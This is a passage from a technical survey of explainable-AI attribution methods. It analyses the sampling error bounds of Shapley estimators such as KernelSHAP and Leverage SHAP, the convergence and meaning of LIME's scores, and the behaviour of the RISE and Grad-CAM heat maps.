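Multiplying the number of features by 20 less than doubles the number of orders required, because the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. But with 20 features, each order takes 19 new evaluations of v, for a total of about 102,000. An exact calculation would take about ten times as many, one for each of the 1,048,576 subsets of features. Sampling saves far more with 50 features, where the bound gives about 298,000 evaluations and an exact calculation takes about 10¹⁵.

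Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for movements as extreme as −1 and 1. If the movements have a standard deviation of 0.2, the central limit theorem suggests that about 60 orders are enough for one feature. But that figure is approximate, and we would have to estimate the standard deviation from the same orders.

An error of 0.05 may also be too large to be useful. Suppose v is 1 if all 30 features of a model keep the applicant's values, and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is then 1/30, or about 0.033, so a program that gave every feature a score of 0 would meet the guarantee. We might prefer a guarantee that the error is at most, say, 10% of the true value, but Musco and Witter note that estimating Shapley values to within such a proportion is NP-hard, so no method that is efficient in all cases is known or expected.

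Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, avoid the union bound by controlling the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For d features, a failure probability of δ and values of v no larger than C in size, their bound on the number of evaluations is

4dDC² ln(2/δ) / ε²

where D depends on how the program draws subsets and stays bounded as d grows. With the best way of drawing them, D is about 6.2 for 20 features. A typical error of 0.05 per feature corresponds to a total error of about 0.22, which takes about 36,500 evaluations for 95% confidence. This is roughly a third of the 102,000 above, but the guarantee is weaker, since one score could be off by 0.2 if the others were accurate enough.

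### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by regression. It gives each subset S, other than the empty set and the full set, the weight

(d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

and looks for the scores whose sums over the features in S come closest to v(S) − v(∅) in weighted squared error. The scores must also add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the regression includes every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice the program draws subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to those.

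Covert and Lee prove that this estimator is consistent, but they could not determine whether it is unbiased. The solution multiplies one random quantity by the inverse of another, and the average of such a product is hard to work out. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the estimator cannot be unbiased. At any sample size, there is a positive probability that the program draws the same subset every time, and then the regression has no unique solution. The estimator's expected value therefore does not exist, even though the Shapley values it estimates are well defined.

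In practice the bias hardly matters. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census-income model 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was variance. They also built an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. One of the two random quantities depends only on how the program draws subsets, so this version calculates its expected value exactly and estimates only the other. The next table compares how many samples each version needed for the same accuracy, with the fastest version set to 1. The paired versions draw each subset together with its complement (all the other features).

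| Dataset | Unbiased | Unbiased, paired | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 381 | 129 | 12.7 | 1 |
| Bank marketing | 176 | 91 | 7.4 | 1 |
| German credit | 17,437 | 422 | 13.7 | 1 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 90 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 |

Without pairing, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original. The lender's formula helps explain why. When v is additive, KernelSHAP finds the exact scores as soon as it has enough different subsets to solve the regression. The unbiased version averages the raw values of v with random weights, so its scores remain noisy even in this easy case.

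Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that this explanation holds quite generally. The main part of the error of many Shapley estimators comes from averaging terms of the form

weight(S) × [ v(S) − h(S) ]

where h is an approximation to v that the method uses openly or implicitly. For the unbiased version h is 0, and for KernelSHAP it is an additive function. A closer approximation leaves less to estimate by sampling. Liu and colleagues use this to design their own method, which spends some evaluations on choosing h and the sampling probabilities and then draws fresh subsets for the estimate.

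Pairing works for a different reason. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) split v into an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, where Sᶜ is the complement of S. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that pairing keeps the even part from affecting the regression. For the unbiased estimators that Li and colleagues study, pairing reduces the error if v(S) × v(Sᶜ) is positive on average, which is normal for a model that returns a probability. But if v takes both positive and negative values, pairing can increase the error.

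### Error bounds for a finite sample

Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP is consistent, but not how accurate it is after 1,000 samples. Mayer and Wüthrich came closer by proving that, for a large sample size n, its errors follow a bell curve and shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each sample size on a game with four features, and their formula for the spread of the errors matched the results well with as few as 256 samples. But four features leave only 14 subsets to draw from, so 256 samples include each one about 18 times on average. With 30 features, 256 samples would cover almost none of the subsets.

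Musco and Witter prove a bound for a finite sample. Their method, Leverage SHAP, is KernelSHAP with a different way of drawing subsets. It first picks a size from 1 to d − 1, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets. With a number of evaluations of order

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

the total squared error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. Here γ measures how badly the best additive function fits v. The number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but the guarantee is weak for a model with strong interactions, because γ is then large. This seems to be a real difficulty and not just a weakness of the proof, since all the regression-based methods in their experiments became less accurate as γ increased.

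Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on tree models, for which the exact values are available. On average, it halved the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software library. With ten evaluations per feature, its median squared error on a dataset called Communities was 0.9% of the sum of the squared true scores, compared with 1.6% for the optimised KernelSHAP and 8.8% for a basic version. Because these errors are squared, 0.9% corresponds to an error of nearly 10% of the overall size of the scores.

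*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first finite-sample bound for KernelSHAP itself, eight years after Lundberg and Lee introduced the method. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound is never worse than the one for Leverage SHAP's way of drawing subsets, and for some models it is much better. This does not contradict Musco and Witter's experiments, because the actual error can be smaller than the bound. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, each method did best in some settings.

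The bounds also differ in how fast the number of evaluations grows as the allowed failure probability, δ, shrinks. In Musco and Witter's bound and in Chen and colleagues', the main term is proportional to 1/δ, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% takes about ten times as many evaluations. Li and colleagues' bound depends on ln(2/δ), so the same reduction takes 1.6 times as many.

Some fast methods are not guaranteed to converge to the Shapley values. They fit a simpler model, often a collection of decision trees, to the sampled values of v and return that model's exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that if v does not have this simpler form, the answer may stay wrong even with unlimited evaluations. At about 100 evaluations per feature, though, such a method had a smaller error than permutation sampling on five of their eight datasets. Permutation sampling is unbiased and consistent,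 but these guarantees do not determine which method is more accurate with a practical number of evaluations.

A corrected version of the method estimates the gap between v and the simpler model by sampling and adds the result to the answer. The correction makes the method consistent, and the corrected version beat the uncorrected one on all eight datasets.

### Too few queries for any method

The bounds so far give a sufficient number of evaluations. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many are necessary. They treat an explanation as a message and each evaluation of the model on a masked input as one use of a noisy communication channel.

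Suppose that exactly k of the d features matter and that every set of k features is equally likely. Identifying the right set then takes log₂(d choose k) bits of information. If each query yields at most C bits, T queries yield at most TC bits. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if identifying the set requires more than C bits per query, any estimator's probability of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as T and the number of possible sets grow together, however much computing power the estimator has.

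For example, there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, so identifying the right set takes 26.2 bits. With normally distributed noise, a query yields at most

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits, which is half a bit if the two variances are equal. Reliable recovery therefore needs at least 53 queries. With 20 queries the program gets at most 10 bits, and a standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, implies that it will name the wrong set at least 58% of the time.

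Karakaya and Ercetin also prove that an exhaustive search over all the sets succeeds, with probability approaching 1, when the required rate is below C. In an experiment with 12 features, of which 2 mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. A regression that favours few non-zero scores, like LIME's, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, the basis of KernelSHAP, needed the most. A practical method can therefore fail even when the queries contain enough information.

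The theorem needs two qualifications. Karakaya and Ercetin state it even for masks that depend on the hidden answer, but such masks could encode the answer. The proof fails for these masks because it drops a non-negative term from an upper bound. That term is zero if the program draws its masks at random in advance, as LIME and KernelSHAP do.

The more serious qualification is that most trained models have no noise and return the same output every time for the same input. Without noise, the formula above gives infinite capacity and the lower bound disappears. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the gap between the model and a linear approximation as if it were normally distributed noise. They justify this by saying that it gives a lower bound on the capacity, but a proof of impossibility needs an upper bound. If the real capacity is higher, some method might succeed where the calculation implies that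 none can.

For a deterministic model, the threshold is therefore better evidence about linear regression than about all methods. The same is true of an experiment in which Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph into more and more patches while keeping the number of queries at 300. The explanation lost its correlation with the truth as the number of patches approached 300, but they used a form of linear regression, which usually performs poorly when it has as many unknowns as equations.

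### Intervals around the scores

A single score doesn't show how far off it might be. With permutation sampling, it is easy to compute an approximate 95% confidence interval, which is the average movement plus or minus 1.96 × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the movements across m orders. In the example with two features and a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 orders give a margin of about 0.1. If a program reports 95% intervals for 20 features, we should expect about one to miss the true value. For 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the union bound requires a margin of about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96.

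These intervals can fail badly when a feature matters only in rare orders. In the example where all 30 features must keep the applicant's values, a feature gets credit only when it comes last. A given feature has a 3.4% chance of never coming last in 100 orders. All its recorded movements are then 0, and so is their standard deviation, so the program reports a score of exactly 0 with no margin of error. On average, this happens to about one of the 30 features.

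KernelSHAP's estimate is not a simple average, so Covert and Lee calculate separate estimates from small batches of samples during the run. They measure how much these estimates vary and scale the variance down to the full sample size, assuming that it falls in proportion to 1/n. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Under the same assumption, if the largest standard error is still 5% of the gap after 1,000 samples, the program will need about 25,000 in total.

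The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, can also give intervals without running the model again. The program draws a new list of subsets at random from those it has already evaluated, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of each feature's scores form its interval. If the program sampled subsets in pairs, it should redraw whole pairs, because the two subsets in a pair are not independent.

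Resampling subsets alone does not show the error from the background file. For the lender's formula, every list of subsets gives an income score of −2.2, so the interval would have zero width even though the score is 0.2 too low. If the program has kept the model's output for each background case, it can resample the cases too, and the interval will reflect the typical error of 0.2.

Slack and colleagues took a Bayesian approach in two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They assume that the model's output on each altered copy is a linear function of the features plus a normally distributed error, whose variance is larger for copies with less weight. From this they calculate a probability distribution for each score. The distribution is centred on the score that their version of LIME or KernelSHAP would report anyway, and its spread gives a credible interval, which contains the score with a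 stated probability if the assumptions hold.

In one example from a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME's scores with 100 altered copies contradicted its scores with 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals explained the difference. They overlapped with 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but with 2,000 they were narrow enough to show that it was the defendant being female.

Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more copies a program needs. After S copies, the additional number for a 95% interval that extends W on either side of the score is about

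4s² / [ π̄ × (W/1.96)² ] − S

where s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight of a copy. If 200 copies give s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.02 takes about 3,640 more.

As the number of copies grows, the interval shrinks toward zero even if the linear function fits the model badly. Slack and colleagues therefore report a separate measure of fit. A narrow interval with a poor fit means the program has found the best linear function accurately, but that function describes the model badly.

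The intervals can also be too narrow, because the assumed error variance is inversely proportional to a copy's weight. A copy with almost no weight should then have an enormous error, which is impossible if the model returns a probability. Suppose that a tenth of the copies have a weight of 1, the rest have almost none, and the linear function fits all of them about equally well. Only a tenth of the copies affect the scores, but the variance formula counts them all, so the calculated variance is ten times too small and the interval is about a third as wide as it should be.

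## LIME under the three criteria

By the time Ghidini wrote, Damien Garreau and his co-authors had analysed the versions of LIME for tables, images and text. They proved that its scores converge to fixed values as the number of perturbation samples grows, and derived formulas for those values. LIME therefore does better on existence and convergence than its reputation suggests. The formulas also show what the scores measure, which is not what most users would guess.

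### How the tabular version works

Suppose that the lender's applicants have normally distributed incomes and debts, with means of £40,000 and £20,000 and standard deviations of £10,000. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the default program would explain the refusal:

1. It cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For income the cuts are at about £33,300, £40,000 and £46,700, so the applicant is in the lowest bin. The same is true for debt.
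2. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the applicant. For each feature of each copy, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It turns each copy into a list z of ones and zeros. An entry is 1 if the copy's value is in the applicant's own bin. A copy with an income of £25,000 and a debt of £30,000 becomes (1, 0).
4. It gives each copy the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features in a different bin from the applicant's and ν is the bandwidth.
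5. It fits a linear function of z to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the scores.

The program draws each feature separately, so any correlation between income and debt disappears from the copies. Like marginal Shapley values, LIME's scores can therefore depend on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

The weights are supposed to make the explanation local, but the default bandwidth is so large that they barely do. Garreau and von Luxburg give this bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features. A copy that shares none of the applicant's bins then has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares all of them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as ¾√d, which would make the smallest weight 0.41. With either value, the linear function has to fit the model across the whole range of the data.

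### A limit for every bounded model

Replacing the sum over copies in LIME's original formula with an expected value, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does, gives a fixed target. If we add a leading 1 to z for the intercept, weighted least squares returns

β̂ = (average of π z zᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of π z f(x))

where x is a copy and π is its weight. Both averages are over independent copies, so by the law of large numbers they converge to their expected values, Σ = E[π z zᵀ] and Γ = E[π z f(x)]. The scores therefore converge to

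β = Σ⁻¹Γ

provided that Σ has an inverse and Γ is finite. Σ has an inverse because every feature can land inside or outside the applicant's bin independently of the others. Γ is finite if the model's output is bounded, as a probability is.

LIME's target therefore exists for every bounded model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and that a feature the model ignores gets a score of 0. They also show that small changes to the model have limited effects on the scores. With ten features and the default settings, if two models never differ by more than 0.01 on any copy, the Euclidean distance between their explanations is at most 0.14. The models must agree this closely on the unrealistic copies, not only on real applicants.

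### What the scores measure

Σ⁻¹Γ is a target in the trivial sense that it is whatever the algorithm converges to. To judge correctness, we need to know what it means. Garreau and von Luxburg first worked this out for linear models, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, in a simplified version of LIME. In this version, each feature of a copy is normally distributed with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σ. The weight exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/(2ν²)) depends on the actual distance between the copy x and the explained input ξ, not on the bins they share. Their theorem is that the score of feature j converges to

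βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

To define θⱼ and αⱼ, multiply the normal curve for feature j by the weight. The result, after rescaling, is another normal curve, with

mean μ̃ⱼ = (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ)/(ν² + σ²)

variance σ̃² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²)

Its mean lies between the average input and the explained input, and moves towards the explained input as the bandwidth shrinks. The explained value ξⱼ is in a bin with edges q₋ and q₊, and αⱼ is the share of the new curve inside that bin. If φ is the standard normal density, then

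θⱼ = σ̃ [ φ((q₊ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃) − φ((q₋ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃) ]

so θⱼ compares the heights of the curve at the two edges.

The proof calculates Σ and Γ exactly. Because the features are independent, Σ contains only the αⱼ, their products and a common factor, so it is simple enough to invert by hand. Standard inequalities, including Hoeffding's, then bound the distance between the sample averages and their expected values.

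The formula has a simpler reading. For a normal curve, −θⱼ/αⱼ is the gap between the average inside the bin and the overall average, and θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) is the corresponding gap for values outside the bin. Subtracting one from the other gives

βⱼ = aⱼ × (weighted average of xⱼ inside the bin − weighted average outside it)

The score is therefore proportional to the slope aⱼ, but the other factor can differ between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, eight unused features and a bandwidth of 1. The unused features correctly scored 0, apart from sampling noise. The features x₁ and x₂ have slopes of equal size but scored about 11.4 and −4.1. Someone who compared the sizes of these scores would conclude that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the scores.

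Because the default weights depend only on the bins, a feature's score in a linear model is its slope times the difference between the average of the applicant's bin and the average of the other three, whatever the bandwidth. In the lender's case, the average income is about £27,300 in the lowest bin and £44,200 in the other three, so income gets 2 × (2.73 − 4.42) = −3.4, and debt gets +1.7. When LIME switched features off by setting them to their averages, income got −2 and debt got +1.

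All applicants in the same bins get the same explanation. Someone who earns £20,000 and someone who earns £33,000 both get −3.4 for income, although the lender's formula puts them 2.6 points apart. At £34,000, just across the bin's edge, LIME's income score jumps to −0.9, while the output of the lender's formula changes by only 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain why other researchers found LIME's explanations unstable.

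The fitted function can also be wrong about the very input it explains. For a linear model, the fitted function's prediction at the applicant converges to the model's output at the weighted average of the applicant's bins. For the refused applicant, that output is 4.73 while the actual score is 5, and more copies will not remove the difference. In general, the error is zero only if the applicant is at this average or the errors from different features cancel out.

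For nonlinear models and a large bandwidth, the target is the average output for copies inside the applicant's bin minus the average for copies outside it. The limit for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) has the same form, with a patch's score equal to the average output with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden. Both targets can be stated without mentioning regression, and LIME estimates them correctly. But they are averages over many altered inputs, so a user who wants to know what would happen near the original input can easily misread them.

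Suppose a model returns 1 for applicants in the lowest income bin and the highest debt bin, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant in the lowest bin for both is far from the region where the output is 1, so small changes in income or debt would not affect the output. But a quarter of the copies in the lowest income bin are also in the highest debt bin, so income gets a score of +0.25. An applicant inside the region gets the same score for income. Garreau and von Luxburg consider such scores undesirable artifacts, although they expect them to be less visible when there are many features.

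For images, a patch's score depends on how LIME divides the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui study a model that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over p patches, each patch gets a score of about 1/2^(p−1). The score is therefore about 1 if the shape lies in one patch, but about 1/16 for each patch if it spans five, even though all five are essential. LIME also hides a patch by filling it with its average colour. This hardly changes a patch of clear sky, so such a patch can score close to 0 even if the model relies on it.

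*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis to a small neural network with attention, the mechanism language models use to weight the words in a text. It shows that LIME's score for a word is approximately 1.5 times the word's contribution to the output minus the contribution of the placeholder that replaces it. A word's contribution is the attention it receives times the value the network's later steps compute from it. Unlike attention weights, which are always positive, LIME's score can be negative, so LIME can detect that a word counts against the prediction. The theorem covers a single layer and long texts without repeated words, but in experiments the approximation also worked for texts with repeated words.

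### Features that disappear

In the simplified version, a feature's score is exactly 0 when θⱼ is 0, whatever its slope. This happens when the curve has the same height at both edges of the bin, which means that μ̃ⱼ is exactly in the middle. Solving for the bandwidth gives

ν² = σ² (2ξⱼ − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μⱼ)

if the right-hand side is positive. It is positive when the middle of the bin lies between the average input and the explained input. In the experiment with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear. The first feature kept a nonzero score, so the bandwidth was not simply too small for LIME to work.

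The score changes sign below the critical bandwidth. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution, the model's slope is 10 and the explained value is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The score is 1.3 at a bandwidth of 1, zero at 0.69 and −1.9 at 0.4. It becomes negative because the explained value is closer to the upper edge of the bin than to the lower one, so at a small bandwidth most of the weight outside the bin belongs to higher values. Being in the bin is then associated with a lower output than being outside it, even though the output rises with the feature everywhere.

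The default weights prevent this for linear models, because the bandwidth drops out of the score, but the number of bins can have a similar effect. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, for an input near the middle of the range. With four bins, the features had clearly nonzero scores. With five, every score was close to 0, because the input fell in the central bin, whose average equals the average of the others. A score of 0 is correct as a comparison between that bin and the rest, but a user who takes it to mean that the feature does not matter will be wrong about all ten features.

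For nonlinear models, the bandwidth can still change the sign of a score under the default weights. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default for text is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

### How many copies are enough

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with default weights and a bounded model, LIME's scores come within any chosen distance of their limit, with any chosen probability below 1, once the program draws enough copies. For a ten-feature model that outputs a probability, their formula requires about 1.5 × 10²⁰ copies to keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the program draws 5,000.

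This number is sufficient, but far fewer copies would do. At the default bandwidth, each score is close to the difference between two averages, one over about 1,250 copies and the other over about 3,750. The standard deviation of a probability is at most 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.016. Over ten features and the intercept, the typical total error is about 0.05, which is within the target. Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments with 5,000 copies also closely match the theoretical limits.

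The theorems for images and text have similar forms. The next table omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on the required accuracy ε, which is 1/ε² in every case. The third row comes from *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which analyses images with a different weight. The fourth row is for that paper's own variant of LIME.

| Version | Factor for d features | Factor for the bandwidth | Bandwidth factor at 0.25 |
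|---|---|---|---|
| Images, cosine distance (Garreau and Mardaoui) | d⁷ | e^(4/ν²) | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Text, cosine distance (Mardaoui and Garreau) | d⁹ | e^(10/ν²) | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |
| Images, Euclidean distance (Tan and colleagues) | d⁹ × 2^(8d) | e^(8/σ²) | 4 × 10⁵⁵ |
| GLIME-Binomial (Tan and colleagues) | d⁵ | e^(4/σ²) | 6 × 10²⁷ |

These theorems guarantee that LIME converges, but nobody could draw this many copies, so they are useless for choosing a sample size. They also cannot show that one method needs more copies than another. The last two rows do not support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more copies than their variant, because a smaller number might also be enough for LIME.

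### GLIME

The evidence that LIME converges slowly is stronger in the setting that Tan and colleagues study. They weight each copy of the image by exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of hidden patches. With σ = 0.25, each hidden patch multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. LIME hides each patch with probability ½, so a copy of an image with 20 patches typically has about ten hidden and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two copies in 100,000 have fewer than two patches hidden. Almost none of the copies therefore affect the fit, and LIME's penalty on large coefficients pushes the scores towards 0.

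In one example, Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice, with 16,384 copies each time, and compared the highest-scoring patches. The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of patches on both divided by the number on at least one, was below 0.4.

Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) instead of ½ and counts every copy equally, so copies with few hidden patches come up often instead of getting large weights. The target stays the same if the penalty is rescaled to match. At σ = 0.25, Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies, while LIME's index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000.

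This stability can come from samples that contain no information about which patches matter. At σ = 0.25, the formula hides a patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so with 20 patches and 400 copies there is a 99.9% chance that every copy is identical to the original image. Two runs on such samples can agree perfectly. Tan and colleagues' results at larger values of σ fit this explanation. With 128 copies, the index was 0.95 at σ = 0.25 but only 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 1.

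The problem also depends on the choice of distance. Tan and colleagues set the program to Euclidean distance, while Garreau and Mardaoui describe cosine distance as the default for images. With cosine distance and the same bandwidth, an image with half its patches hidden has a weight of 0.50 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. This is why Garreau and Mardaoui's bound has no factor that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

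A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the pixels instead of hiding patches. Its index was about 0.9 at every σ Tan and colleagues tried. It also removes the need to choose a replacement for hidden patches. When they compared six replacements for LIME, including black, white and the patch's average colour, the explanations often differed on which patch was most important, even with more than 2,000 copies. But GLIME-Gauss measures how the output responds to noise, rather than to the loss of a patch, so its stability is no evidence that LIME's scores are easy to estimate.

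### Between the theorems and the software

The theorem for linear models assumes normally distributed copies and Euclidean weights. The later theorems for tables, images and text drop these assumptions and require only a bounded model, but they still don't cover all of the software.

The least important omission is the penalty on large coefficients. By default, the program adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the weighted squared errors. The errors add up over thousands of copies while the penalty stays fixed, so its influence vanishes as the number of copies grows. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the default penalty made no visible difference, and only a penalty a thousand times larger shrank the scores. But the penalty matters when the weights are tiny, as in Tan and colleagues' setting.

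The tabular theorem also assumes continuous features and an input within the range of the bins. It does not apply to an applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data, although a lender may especially want an explanation for such an unusual case.

A bigger gap is that the theorems describe LIME's scores without feature selection. Many users ask LIME for only the few most important features, and the program chooses these before it fits the final function. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME gives no guarantee about which features it selects. Even if every score converges, two features with nearly equal scores can swap places between runs, so a user who sees only one of them can get a different explanation from one run to the next.

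Recent work has mostly changed LIME instead of closing these gaps. *Green LIME* (2025) drops the bins and chooses the copies using methods from experimental design. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) favours copies that are close to the input and reveal most about the coefficients that are still uncertain, and it derives how many queries are sufficient for this procedure. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports fitting the model more closely than LIME does on several datasets.

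*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many more variants. Each new way of drawing or weighting the copies can change the limit, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats each one as a separate method. A theorem about the default program therefore may not hold for a variant.

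## Heat maps for images: Grad-CAM, RISE and gradient methods

Besides LIME, Ghidini names Grad-CAM and RISE as popular methods without theoretical guarantees. Both produce heat maps, but her criteria apply to them differently. RISE estimates an average over random masks, so it has a target and its estimates converge. Grad-CAM evaluates a fixed formula without sampling, so the convergence criterion does not apply, and nobody has stated what the formula should measure. Some gradient-based methods have a precise target, while others reproduce parts of the image.

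### RISE and its masks

For an image I and a random mask M, which is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, the target that Petsiuk and colleagues define for pixel λ is

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

where f is the model's score for some class and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In one of their examples, a model detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep. The program draws N masks and computes

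Ŝ(λ) = [ 1 / (N × E[M(λ)]) ] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

If the score is a probability, the target always exists and the estimator is unbiased. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a convergence rate. If pixels are visible half the time on average, about 2,950 masks are enough to keep the error for one chosen pixel below 0.05 with 95% confidence. About 11,600 masks are enough for all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image at once.

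The estimator adds avoidable noise by dividing by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. If a model always returned 1, the true map would be flat, but 1,000 masks would produce random speckle of about 3%. Dividing by the actual number would remove this speckle.

The masks in the program differ slightly from those in the definition. Petsiuk and colleagues generate small grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them at random, so many pixels are dimmed instead of fully visible or hidden. Covert and colleagues point out that the program estimates the expected score given that a pixel is visible only if we ignore this enlargement. With soft masks, the estimates converge to E[f × M(λ)] / E[M(λ)], a weighted average in which a mask that leaves the pixel at half brightness counts half as much as one that leaves it fully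 visible. This target also exists, so the mismatch is easy to fix by changing the definition.

The user also has to accept a distribution of masks, which can determine which part of the image matters most. Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if patches A and B are both visible, plus 0.3 if patch C is visible. If each patch is visible with probability p, independently of the others, A and B each have importance 0.9p and C has importance 0.6p² + 0.3.

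| Probability that a patch is visible | A and B | C | A patch the model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

C ranks first when the masks hide most of the image, because A is useless without B and B is rarely visible, but A and B rank first when the masks hide little. Both rankings are exact, so using more masks would not show which one is right.

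The last column shows that a patch the model ignores gets the average score over all masks rather than 0. A RISE map therefore violates the axiom that unused features score zero, and only the differences between its values are informative. Subtracting the average score would fix this without changing the ranking of patches.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE partly with a deletion test, which blanks out pixels from highest-scoring to lowest and measures how fast the class probability falls. RISE did well, but the test removes pixels in much the same way as RISE's masks do, so it favours RISE's target over others.

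### Grad-CAM and the unseen half of the image

If B⁽¹⁾, …, B⁽ⱽ⁾ are the feature maps in a late layer of the network, Grad-CAM computes

αᵥ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂B⁽ᵛ⁾

heat map = max(0, Σ αᵥ B⁽ᵛ⁾)

The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The weight αᵥ is one number for the whole map, even if later layers use different parts of the map differently. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions, top and bottom, and returns 2 × top. The gradients are 2 and 0, so αᵥ is their average, 1. If both positions have the value 3, Grad-CAM gives both a score of 3, although the bottom has no influence on the output.

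Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that this can happen in a simple image network. It has one layer of V filters, a step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and a linear final layer whose weights for the lower half of the image are zero. The other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as they might be before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

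[ (V − 20)/√V ] × √( h′w′/(16π) ) × [ τ²/(hw) ] × ‖m‖

where the feature maps measure h × w before the blocks are merged and h′ × w′ afterwards, and ‖m‖ is the overall brightness of the patch of image at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network cannot use.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a given unseen position gets a positive value in at most about half of untrained networks. Reversing the sign of every weight in the final layer reverses the sign of the weighted sum of the maps, so in an untrained network the sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces the negative values with 0, which makes the average over these networks positive.

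The experiments on a trained network are stronger evidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, with some weights fixed at zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The correct class was among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the unrestricted version. They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. They measured error as the heat map's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the unseen part, divided by its norm over the whole image. A correct map would score 0% and a uniformly bright one 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other, and six of the seven related methods scored between 18% and 56%.

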